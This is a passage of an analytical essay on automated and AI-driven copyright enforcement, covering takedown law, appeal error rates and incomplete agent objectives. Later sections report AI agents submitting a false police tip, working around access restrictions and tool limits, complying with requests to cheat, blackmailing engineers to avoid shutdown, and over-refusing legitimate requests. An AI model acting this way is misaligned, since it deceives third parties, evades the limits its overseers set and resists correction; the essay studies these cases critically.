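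European law also regulates appeals. Balkinization's *Why there is no due process online* (2019) summarises Article 17(9) of the EU copyright directive, which requires rights holders to justify their removal requests, requires human review of users' complaints, and calls for a way to settle disputes outside the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act, a broader law on online platforms that has applied in full since February 2024, bars platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, so even a very good AI reviewer could not make the decision alone.

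The Act also adopts much of the fee arrangement that Fiala and Husovec tested. Users can take a platform's decision to a certified outside body for little or no money, and the platform pays if the user wins. But the final law made the body's rulings non-binding, while the body in the experiment could order the platform to restore material. Since most of the experiment's gains came from those orders, real gains will probably be smaller unless platforms choose to comply.

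The Act also lets certain organisations represent users, which may help people who are too intimidated to complain themselves. YouTube accepts counter-notices from these organisations. Fiala and Husovec had earlier suggested something similar, in which charities would take on small cases that no individual would pursue.

Requiring human review of disputes is practical mainly because so few uploaders file them. At five minutes each, the 12.8 million disputes of 2025 would take about 535 full-time reviewers. Reviewing all 2.5 billion claims at that rate would take more than 100,000. If a better process made uploaders ten times as likely to dispute, the disputes alone would take more than 5,000 reviewers, and a platform would have a strong incentive to spend less time on each case. Rijo notes that in November 2025 YouTube creators reported having appeals rejected within minutes, which made them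 doubt that anyone had read the appeals.

### Faster removal and likeness claims

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, gives uploaders less protection for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

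The Act has no counter-notice process, so uploaders have no statutory way to get removed material restored. A platform that removes a lawful picture in good faith is not liable for it, but one that ignores valid requests can face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Platforms therefore have at least as strong an incentive to remove doubtful material as they do under the DMCA.

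There is a good reason for the difference. Wrongly leaving a stolen song up for two weeks costs its owner money, which a court can award later, but wrongly leaving up an intimate image does harm that nobody can undo, and few people have a legitimate reason to post one without consent. This argument assumes the requests are genuine, though. EFF and other digital rights groups warned that people would use the process against lawful material, and the history of false copyright notices suggests some will. A short right of reply after removal would do victims little harm, since the image would already be offline.

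YouTube's own rules also let a person, or someone acting for them, file a likeness claim, which is a complaint that a video contains an AI-generated or altered version of their face or voice. The claim can block the video completely. It carries no strike and has no option to share the revenue.

Rijo lists four grounds for disputing such a claim, which YouTube announced on 19 August 2026. The uploader can argue that the person gave explicit consent, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that nobody altered it or made it with AI, or that the person doesn't appear in it. The last ground concerns a matching error, and a reviewer could often settle it by watching the video. Consent depends on documents. It may be hard to establish from a recording alone that it is authentic, and the uploader may have no other evidence.

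The parody ground is the most surprising, because YouTube tells uploaders facing copyright claims that it can't judge fair use, which is why it sends their disputes to the claimant. As Rijo describes it, a reviewer applying the new ground has to make much the same kind of editorial judgement. YouTube hasn't said how long these reviews take, whether a person always makes the decision, or how often uploaders win. Delay matters more for a likeness claim than for a typical Content ID claim, because the whole video can stay offline until somebody answers.

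## What a more capable agent could judge better

Content ID can't tell a law lecture from an advert, but a person who watches thirty seconds of each can, and a language model probably can too. But better judgement would prevent only the wrong claims that poor judgement caused. Others happen because the people involved lack a fact, such as who owns a song or whether the uploader paid for a licence, or because the claimant had no reason to look. The table sorts some familiar cases by what would have prevented them.

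| Wrong claim or removal | What would have prevented it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Song clips in the New York law school's panel | Noticing that the speakers were analysing the songs | Judgement |
| James Rhodes playing Bach | Hearing that it was a different pianist | Judgement |
| Ulrich Kaiser's Biber recording | The publication date and the German term | Facts |
| MediaMuv's 50,000 songs | Knowing who owned them | Facts |
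| 57,555 requests about four closed file-sharing sites | Opening one link per site | Incentives |
| Lawful sites cut off during Spanish football matches | Looking up what else used each address | Incentives |

The categories overlap, because general knowledge can sometimes make up for a missing fact. A model with general knowledge about NASA could have inferred that the Mars footage was probably the agency's own, which a better matcher could not have done.

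### Fair use

*Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ho, Colby and Fisher, 2025) presents a prototype for people who receive a takedown notice and have no lawyer. The user describes the dispute, and the software searches 209 cases for relevant rulings. A language model, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, then analyzes the four fair use factors and gives an overall assessment.

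A ruling can closely resemble a dispute and still carry little legal weight. The prototype therefore ranks rulings by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × text similarity + w₂ × citations + w₃ × court rank

It measures the last two with PageRank, which gives a citation more weight if the ruling it comes from is itself often cited. Ho and colleagues compared equal weights with ranking by text similarity alone, using 20 real complaints that never reached a court decision. On a scale from 0 to 1, equal weights raised the average authority of the retrieved rulings from 0.026 to 0.213 and lowered their average text similarity from 0.753 to 0.521.

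Neither number measures whether the fair use assessments were right. Authority made up two-thirds of the new formula, so it was almost bound to rise, and there were no rulings on the 20 complaints to compare the answers with. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that losing text similarity might make the analysis worse. They also warn that the model can draw overconfident conclusions from a vague description, which a worried uploader is likely to type.

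A tougher test is to have models predict rulings that courts haven't made yet. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the US Supreme Court's 2025–26 term, including *Cox v. Sony*. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual performance measures made them look better than they were. This can easily happen because the court overturns most of the decisions it reviews, so a forecaster that always predicted reversal would seem skilled. Few of the cases involved copyright, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the study is more useful as a warning about scoring than as evidence of what models can't do.

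Models also have to apply the right country's law. *CrossLex* (2026) tested them on comparable legal questions from China, California and Germany and found persistent difficulties. The researchers kept a question only if several models agreed on the answer and its citations, and a legal professional then approved it. That presumably removed some of the hardest questions, which makes the models' difficulties with the rest more significant.

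Some fair use questions have no agreed answer to test a model against. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) reports that two California judges found in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, while a Delaware court rejected the defence for a legal research tool trained on Westlaw's case summaries. An appeals court upheld the Delaware ruling in September 2026. The facts differed, so the rulings may be compatible, but nobody could have confidently predicted all three.

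An enforcement agent doesn't have to settle questions that hard. It could claim only obvious copies and leave doubtful uses online for a person to review, which would also fit the EU court's ruling on filters. Many errors in takedown notices take even less legal skill to catch, such as mistaking *The House of Usher* for the singer Usher's work.

### How similar is too similar

A novel can infringe another novel's copyright by reusing its plot and characters in new words. American courts first compare the protected elements of the two works. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that they then ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the "total concept and feel" substantially similar. A language model can at least attempt this judgment, which fingerprint matching can't make.

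*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) splits the question into smaller ones based on EU law. Its ten evaluators cover features such as plot, character and narrative voice, and exceptions such as parody and quotation. Each evaluator gives a language model a definition and a list of things to compare, has it choose from a five-level scale, and combines the answers into a score.

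Scharrenberg and Sun tested their similarity measure on text from versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 trained on translated historical Dutch literature. Similarity rose after the training and fell when the researchers made the models unlearn the books, as it should. But some models produced noticeably similar text before they had trained on the books. An enforcement agent that treated any noticeable similarity as copying would accuse writers who had never read the original. Scharrenberg and Sun say that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

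Scores from AIStorySimilarity, the closest earlier system they cite, correlated with human ratings of plot and character at 0.72 to 0.85. That is a respectable result, but the raters judged how similar two stories were, not whether one infringed the other's copyright.

Researchers are trying similar methods on other media. *CopyJudge* (2025) uses models that handle both pictures and text to identify infringing AI-generated images, and *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (2026) proposes a language model judge that would compare melody, rhythm and chords. For video, *MatchLM2Lite* (2026) describes the usual two-step process, in which a fast search finds candidate pairs and a second system decides whether one video reproduces the other. Content ID could likewise add a language model after the match and before the claim, so that the model would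 only have to examine the small share of uploads that match something.

### When copyright runs out

Working out a book's copyright term is a better task for a machine, because the term depends mostly on dates and fixed rules. For American books published from 1931 to 1963, the main question is whether the owner renewed the copyright after 28 years. If not, the book is in the public domain. The New York Public Library has digitised the registration and renewal records, but the text is unstructured and hard to search.

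*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a project that uses a language model to extract details from these records. The model got 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 6% of records have at least one. A mistake could cause the software to miss a renewal and treat a protected book as public domain, so it makes sense that the project sets some cases aside for further investigation.

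People do this work too, but slowly. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025) reports that reviewers for the digital library opened 27,000 items in 2024 after finding them in the public domain. They found another 5,700 still in copyright and recorded when each copyright would expire, so that the library can open the items on time. YouTube could also end claims automatically when copyrights expire, but it would need the expiry dates, which it doesn't require claimants to provide.

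Even a model that read the records perfectly would be limited by gaps in them. Authors Alliance's *The Value of Public Domain Day* notes that nobody can know exactly how many works from 1930 were ever copyrighted, because publishing a work with a proper notice was enough to protect it for 28 years. A model also needs to know which country's law to apply. The prompt in *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (2025) gives a model a book's title and an excerpt, and asks whether the book is in copyright and when protection ends. It doesn't name a country, so no single answer is correct for a book that is in the public domain in Germany but protected in the United States.

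### Ownership and forged evidence

Even an agent that reads documents very well can't tell who owns a song if the documents are private or don't exist. Copyright protection doesn't require registration, so no public registry can be complete, and a platform depends on what the claimant submits. Many people believe that they have to register a work to protect it, a misconception that Wang, Heald and Ge set out to measure in *Creatively Misinformed*.

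A more capable agent would still catch careless frauds. It could have compared Press Gazette's investigation with the Verge article that the investigation had supposedly copied, and it should be suspicious that Graceware's evidence for owning a 1999 game dated from 2021. MediaMuv would be much harder to catch, because nothing in the videos could have shown who owned the songs.

The same technology also makes forgery easier. 404 Media reported on an email from a firm called Commonwealth Legal, which objected to a photo on a website and threatened action unless the owner added a link to another site. The firm didn't exist, and its lawyers' portraits were AI-generated. A language model can write a contract between two record companies as easily as a threatening letter. A forger could also check the contract with a similar model and fix whatever it flagged before sending it to the platform.

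So the most useful checks rely on evidence that the claimant can't easily produce. YouTube has a record of when someone first uploaded a video, and can compare that date with the date of the claimant's own upload. It could also ask for a history of royalty payments, or contact the supposed owner at an address it found independently. After the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update in July 2024, Google received several odd takedown notices that appeared to come from the company, according to Lumen's *What’s Behind The Unusual DMCA Notices From “Crowdstrike”?* An email to CrowdStrike would probably have confirmed whether it sent them.

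### Notices written by AI

The first well-documented AI-written notices are worse than the older template kind. Automattic, the company behind the blog host WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that a vendor called Enforcity has sent it large volumes of AI-generated notices about material that doesn't exist on its services. In the second half of 2025, Automattic processed 838 reports from Enforcity on which it could take no action.

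The vendor's software may recognise the WordPress program, which anyone can install on their own server, and wrongly assume that Automattic hosts the site. If so, the mistake began with a missing fact. But Automattic says it has repeatedly told Enforcity and a few other senders that it doesn't host the material, and they keep sending notices. Automattic suspects that somebody pays them per report, valid or not, which would explain why correcting them hasn't worked.

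In June 2026 Google received notices from a sender calling itself "FIFA World Cup". According to *AI-Generated 'FIFA World Cup' DMCA Notices Ask Google to Delist Pirate Sites*, the detection tool Pangram rated the text 100% AI-generated. The notices listed particular pages but demanded the "complete, permanent de-indexing" of entire domains, which goes well beyond an ordinary takedown notice. The rating doesn't prove that AI wrote the text, and the sender may not have been FIFA. Still, a language model can easily make an excessive demand sound like routine legal procedure.

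It is harder to tell whether AI chose the target. In February 2026 the game store Steam removed *Allumeria*, an independent block-based game like *Minecraft*, after a notice on behalf of Microsoft, which owns *Minecraft*. Craig reports in *Microsoft briefly pulls Minecraft-like indie "Allumeria" from Steam before reversing DMCA takedown* that the evidence was a single screenshot. The developer, Unomelon, suspected that an automated service called Tracer.AI was behind the notice, and 80 Level reports his guess that nobody at Microsoft had looked at the case. Neither has been confirmed. Microsoft withdrew the notice after an outcry. Unomelon had told Kotaku (2026) that the takedown might make the game more popular but carried significant risk.

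Another developer gives a first-hand account in *Copyright infringement claim from Tracer.ai for open source tool*, a post on a forum for the game engine Unity. Tracer.ai had a free browser extension called Unity GUID Resolver removed from Chrome's store, and the developer thinks the name prompted the claim. If so, someone confused copyright with trademark, because copyright doesn't generally protect names. A good language model can distinguish the two if asked to.

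AI writing can also help uploaders. YouTube rejected Samantha Shokin's two counter-notices because it found her reason unclear, and a chatbot could have helped her explain it. But chatbots also invent legal precedents, and uploaders who copy one into a sworn counter-notice may hurt a good case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a count of about 720 federal and 340 state cases in the United States that discuss invented authorities.

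### AI on both sides of an appeal

The best-known complaints about AI deciding appeals concern YouTube channels, most of them closed for spam rather than copyright. YouTube handles copyright closures separately, according to its page *Channel or account terminations*, and Content ID disputes go to the claimant. But the closed-channel cases are the clearest evidence of what happens when a very large platform automates both enforcement and part of the appeal.

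In late October 2025, YouTube removed technology tutorials of a kind it had allowed for years. Belanger (2025) reports in *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* that creators blamed AI because they couldn't find a way to reach a person, and that YouTube denied that automation was responsible. In November, the animator Nani Josh lost a channel with 650,000 subscribers for "spam and scam". PPC Land reports that YouTube rejected the appeal in five minutes, although it had publicly described such appeals as manual. PiunikaWeb (2025) says YouTube had by then admitted using AI to help process appeals.

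YouTube replied on 13 November that staff had gone outside the normal process to review hundreds of complaints from social media. They upheld the vast majority of the channel closures, overturned a handful and found no bugs. The company said it moderates with both automation and human review, and confirmed that each closed channel gets one appeal.

A five-minute rejection doesn't prove that no person was involved, since someone might need only a minute to recognise a channel full of copied clips. YouTube's review is better evidence than the complaints alone, because people who are rightly banned for spam complain too. But YouTube was checking its own decisions, and Creator Handbook points out that the company hasn't published how many closures it reverses on appeal.

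Cost doesn't justify leaving people out of these appeals. YouTube closed 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook. If the owners of 5% of them appealed and a person spent five minutes on each case, YouTube would need about 25 full-time reviewers.

Using AI for appeals is riskier if the AI tends to repeat the original mistake. Suppose that one model decides whether to claim an upload and another decides the appeal, and that each wrongly judges 2% of lawful uploads to be infringing. If e is that error rate and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both get a lawful upload wrong is

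e² + r × e × (1 − e)

The table applies this to 100,000 lawful uploads, of which the first model wrongly claims 2,000. It assumes that every affected uploader appeals.

| Correlation between errors | Wrong claims that survive appeal | Share of wrong claims corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1,804 | 10% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0% |

The appeal model is equally accurate in every row, but at a correlation of 0.9 it corrects only a tenth of the mistakes. The platform could then truthfully report that its second review upheld nearly every decision it checked, but a platform that rarely made mistakes would report the same thing.

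The second reviewer in an appeal will probably repeat some of the first reviewer's mistakes. YouTube says its automated systems learn from data on past human reviews, so they can also learn the reviewers' habitual mistakes. Wording that leads one model to accept a false claim will probably lead a similar model to accept it on appeal. Using a model from another company may help, but even very different models can make the same mistake if they rely on the same false ownership record. An appeal therefore works best if the second reviewer gets evidence the first didn't have, such as the uploader's licence or an explanation of why a clip is in the video.

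Human decisions don't protect users if software can later override them. According to Search Engine Journal, an AI system in the Chase Car case reversed a favourable human verdict months later. European users can at least take such cases to an outside dispute body.

### Who would pay for the reading

The optimistic argument is that careful review will soon be so cheap that nobody can defend sending or accepting notices unread. For a long time that practice was reasonable, because human review cost too much at this scale. If a language model could compare a page with the claimed work for one cent, checking the roughly 5 billion addresses reported to Google in 2025 would have cost about $50 million, which Google could afford. Vendors could spend less by skipping known pirate sites, where review adds little.

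But a vendor that pays nothing for a wrong notice would still lose a cent by checking. If e is the share of notices that are wrong, c the cost of a check that catches all of them, and F what each wrong notice costs the vendor, checking pays when

F > c / e

If 4.2% of notices are plainly wrong, as in Urban and colleagues' sample from 2013, a one-minute human check at 33 cents saves the vendor money only if each wrong notice costs it about $8 or more. For a one-cent check, the threshold is about 24 cents. Cheaper review therefore lets a small penalty justify checking, but vendors still have to face a penalty. Platforms have a similar problem, because the removal threshold worked out earlier counts only their own losses, which may be less than a cent for an obscure page.

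American law currently adds little pressure on vendors, because under the Channel 781 ruling even an unreasonable belief is enough if it is sincere, a standard that EFF's *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) criticizes. A vendor could have a model write a paragraph on fair use for every notice, creating a record of careful thought without dropping any targets. Courts might not accept a program's paragraph as the vendor's own belief. They might also treat a refusal to spend one cent on checking as wilful blindness. The order in *Sosa*, which lets an uploader seek evidence of a studio's review process, could make such refusals easier to prove.

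Platforms already differ greatly in how many requests they refuse, and technology alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Automattic publicly pushes back against bad notices. Microsoft, which has some of the world's best AI, reports that Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million web addresses in copyright removal requests from January to June 2026. That figure covers only requests that met the legal requirements, and most may have been correct. But if all the accepted ones were, Bing's senders would have made errors less than a tenth as often as those in the 2013 sample, which would be surprising.

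A refundable deposit could supply the missing penalty. If a vendor deposited 25 cents per address and lost the money only when the notice was plainly wrong, a 4.2% error rate would cost it about a cent per address, slightly more than the check would cost. A platform that demanded deposits from everyone would risk losing its safe harbour, because the DMCA doesn't make payment a condition of a valid notice. But Google could require deposits for its bulk submission programme, which vendors join by choice.

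## What changes when the enforcement agent chooses its own actions

Content ID can block a video, run ads on it or count its viewers, and the claimant chooses which in advance. An AI agent with a web browser and an email account has many more options. It could search sites nobody told it to search. It could write to the person who posted a page, then to the website, its host, its registrar and the police. If one of them refused, it could reword the complaint and try the next.

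People make these choices now. LaLiga picks the addresses that Spanish internet providers block, and BrandShield says its staff decide what to do about each problem its software reports. A company that gives this job to an AI agent lets the agent choose the remedy as well as search for problems.

The ability to keep trying makes a big difference by itself. Suppose an agent sends an unfounded complaint to many companies, each of which has a 5% chance of accepting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n companies accepts is

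1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each company independently has a 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one does is 64% for 20 companies and 92% for 50. The real figures would be lower because companies tend to make similar mistakes. But a person would probably give up long before the fiftieth letter, while an agent can write one for a few cents.

### Leaving bystanders out of the objective

A narrow enforcement task amounts to a single number for the agent to maximise:

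score = value of the violations stopped − operator's costs

The operator is whoever runs the agent. Harm to third parties doesn't appear in the score, so total welfare is a different number:

welfare = score − harm to third parties

Suppose an agent has found one infringing page on a large website, and removing it is worth $100. The agent can write to the website, write to the host, or tell the registrar that the domain is used for phishing. The registrar will probably force the page offline, but there is a 5% chance that it will suspend the whole domain, which would cost the site's other users $8,000. The expected harm is therefore $400. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

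| Action | Chance the page goes | Operator's cost | Expected harm to others | Agent's score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write to the website | 60% | $2 | $1 | $58 | $57 |
| Write to the host | 80% | $2 | $5 | $78 | $73 |
| Report phishing to the registrar | 95% | $2 | $400 | $93 | −$307 |

An agent that has only the first two actions writes to the host, and welfare is $73. If the operator adds the third action, the agent's score rises by $15 and welfare falls by $380. The agent makes no mistake, since the page does infringe and the agent predicts every outcome correctly. A more capable agent would be more likely to think of the registrar on its own.

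Giving the agent another possible action can't lower the best score it can get, because it can ignore that action. Using the action lowers welfare whenever it adds more harm than it adds to the score. Human vendors have roughly the same incentives, but their employees may hold back out of decency, fear of losing their jobs, or reluctance to do the paperwork.

Making the operator pay for some of the harm would change the agent's choice. If the operator pays a share λ of it, the agent prefers the host when

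78 − 5λ > 93 − 400λ

which means that λ has to be above 3.8%. The operator doesn't need to pay anything close to the full cost, as long as somebody can measure the harm and collect the money.

### Goodhart's law and side effects

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. People usually quote a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen. Counting reported links is a familiar example from copyright enforcement.

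Side effects are a different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its objective mentions only the box. The robot does move the box, just as the complaint to the registrar does remove the page. In both cases, the score accurately measures whether the task was done but leaves out the side effects.

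In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete objective does serious damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, nobody can increase every feature at once. If the robot's optimisation settles, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because if a missing feature were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that feature a little and using the freed resources to increase one in the objective, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

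One of the paper's examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. If all four start at 5, the total value is 20. An algorithm that maximises only revenue and engagement quality would raise each of them to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero, lowering the total to 14.1.

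In the paper's simulation of this website, total value rises at first and then falls quickly. A short trial of an enforcement agent could go well for the same reason. At first the agent has plenty of harmless ways to raise its score, such as writing to websites that respond. Once it has used those up, more of the remaining options would harm other people.

The theorem describes a robot that optimises without limit, but real agents have budgets and usually some training against causing harm. It also depends on a conflict between the features in the objective and those left out. An agent could make its matching more reliable at telling two pianists apart without harming anyone, because this helps both the labels and the pianists. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can do better by periodically revising the objective based on what the robot has done. In enforcement, somebody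 would have to look for the harm to make those revisions.

### Asking for a result instead of an action

An operator who gives an agent a goal doesn't have to specify how to reach it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether not having to specify the method makes people more willing to cheat. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

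One group reported the rolls themselves, and three other groups had a machine do it. The first of these told the machine which number to report for each possible roll. The second picked one of three sets of example reports to train it on, and the third set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". These are the results for the 597 participants:

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
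|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were almost the same. Someone who turns a dial towards profit may not feel that they have asked for a lie, though the machine will report one. A claimant who asks an agent for "maximum removals" is in a similar position. They might refuse to sign a letter accusing a fan page of phishing, but they never have to consider that letter if the agent writes it.

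Whether people become more dishonest when delegating to an AI depends on how they give the instructions. In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, as people do with current AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between instructions for a person and instructions for a machine.

The bigger difference was that the models obeyed requests to cheat more often than people did. When participants asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also ran a version in which participants earned money and had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, the models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of requests for full cheating, while people carried out 25% to 40%, even though people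 lost money by refusing.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A flat prohibition of the specific lie, added to the user's own instructions, worked best, and a general reminder about fairness worked less well. A vendor's agent would therefore probably respond better to "never report a page for phishing unless it asks for a password" than to "act fairly", but someone would have to think of each prohibition in advance.

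All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The dial results are less likely to be outdated, because they measure what people ask for.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 an AI model reported false information about a crime, although nobody had asked it to lie. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

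Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. It is hard to write prohibitions that cover a particular site, such as a murder tip line, if you don't know the agent will visit it.

The tip did little damage because it went to spam and never reached an investigator. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A count of complaints would have shown nothing wrong in the meantime.

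Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when a restriction keeps Claude from completing a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping.

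An enforcement agent will constantly run into restrictions. A host may ask for proof of ownership, or a registrar may say that it handles only phishing. If the agent treats each response as an obstacle to get around, it may start supplying whatever the form seems to require. Nobody has shown that a copyright agent has done this, but the police tip is worryingly similar.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs that contained one, so readers can't calculate how often such incidents happen. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring works reliably.

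### Teams of agents in which nobody checks

A company that automates enforcement at a large scale would probably use many agents, with one searching, another writing complaints and another handling replies. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such a team behaves as well as a single agent running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

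In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager divided it among eight coders who couldn't talk to each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

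Catching fewer cases also saved money, and someone could defend that trade-off. But the same model made a different trade-off when it worked alone, so the team's choice seems to have come from how the researchers divided the work.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several parties could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the problem. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. The difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had done those three things.

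That is good evidence of the cause, but not proof. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each label, but the researchers had told it how each run turned out, which could have influenced its labels. The same explanation worked less well for the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may behave differently.

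The most reliable remedy was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and have the manager write a document of safety requirements. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 percentage points. Having the coders review each other's work or giving them a group chat didn't reliably help, and telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the sepsis gap.

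Responsibility in the itch.io case was split similarly, and an operator could easily recreate that split in its own software by giving each agent a separate step.

### How far the comparison holds

Takedown software such as Content ID neither plans nor deceives, and MediaMuv's lies came from two men. We therefore can't use the copyright record to estimate how often an AI agent would lie, but it does show how easily false statements succeed when the recipient has little reason or ability to check them.

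Evidence about the agents has to come from testing them, and some of it is worrying. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Scientific American reports that in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded agents acting beyond the test's intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. These actions included sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real software maintainer who rejected the agent's code.

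AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so these tests don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. A commercial enforcement agent would presumably have more safeguards, though it would need internet access to do its job.

Another objection is that the worst failures were choices made by the people in charge, so better software would neither cause nor cure them. This objection has considerable merit. Somebody chose to ask Spanish courts for address blocks, and somebody keeps sending Automattic reports about sites it doesn't host. But the dial experiment suggests that the tool affects what people choose. People reported their own rolls honestly, but similar people asked for much more cheating when they could set a goal instead. Anthropic's staff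 gave a model a loose task and an incomplete list of prohibitions, and the model sent the police a false tip that nobody at the company had chosen to send.

The most hopeful objection is that a model trained to consider other people's interests would refuse a bad claim, which Content ID can't do. An AI agent could notice that the fan page links to the company's own website, ask its operator whether the complaint makes sense, and decline to call the page phishing. If most agents did this, some kinds of abuse would become harder than they are now, when a claimant can hire a vendor that never opens the page.

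Relying on this alone would be risky. An agent can only refuse a claim it recognises as bad, and it can't tell from a song that MediaMuv doesn't own it. Training that works for a single agent may also fail in a team, as it did in the sepsis task. Competition between agents adds another risk, because a claimant whose profitable false claim is refused by most vendors' agents can take it to one that will accept it. In an additional experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants who chose an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest ones.

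A cautious agent also makes mistakes by refusing legitimate requests. If it refuses whenever the paperwork is incomplete, it will turn away independent musicians more often than major labels, which have staff to prepare the documents.

The comparison is also limited because American copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to accept notices, and most recipients of other complaints don't have one. The Philadelphia police were free to ignore the tip, and did. Agents that report crimes, tax evasion or breaches of a lease may do less damage than copyright vendors because their reports get less attention. But if AI agents send huge numbers of reports, the recipients will have to filter them more heavily, and may filter out a real witness's tip too. Most copyright mistakes also cost money that somebody can repay, whereas a false report to the police could lead to an arrest.

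### Conditions for giving an agent the job

Probably no one can write an objective that mentions everyone an enforcement agent might harm. But the failures of takedown systems suggest six ways an operator can limit the harm from an incomplete objective.

The first is to require proof that the client has the right to make the complaint before the agent can act for them. MediaMuv and Graceware both got their power from intermediaries that hadn't established who owned the works. The proof should be stronger for more powerful tools, as it already is on YouTube.

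A remedy should also be no larger than the finding behind it. An agent that has found one infringing page should be able to contact only someone who can remove that one page, unless a person approves a wider step. Acting against an entire site can be justified when nearly everything on it infringes, but then the evidence has to cover the entire site. GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories based on a claim about a representative sample. Operators should enforce this limit through the agent's permissions rather than its instructions, because an agent could reason its way around an instruction but can't use a registrar's complaint form it has no access to.

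Operators need to pay for wrong claims, since vendors and claimants have mostly been able to make them for free. In the registrar example, an expected charge of 3.8% of the harm was enough to change the agent's choice. If only one harmful complaint in 50 is detected, the charge for that complaint has to be about 1.9 times the harm it caused to have the same effect. Detecting more of these complaints is worthwhile because more victims get compensation and the penalty can be smaller.

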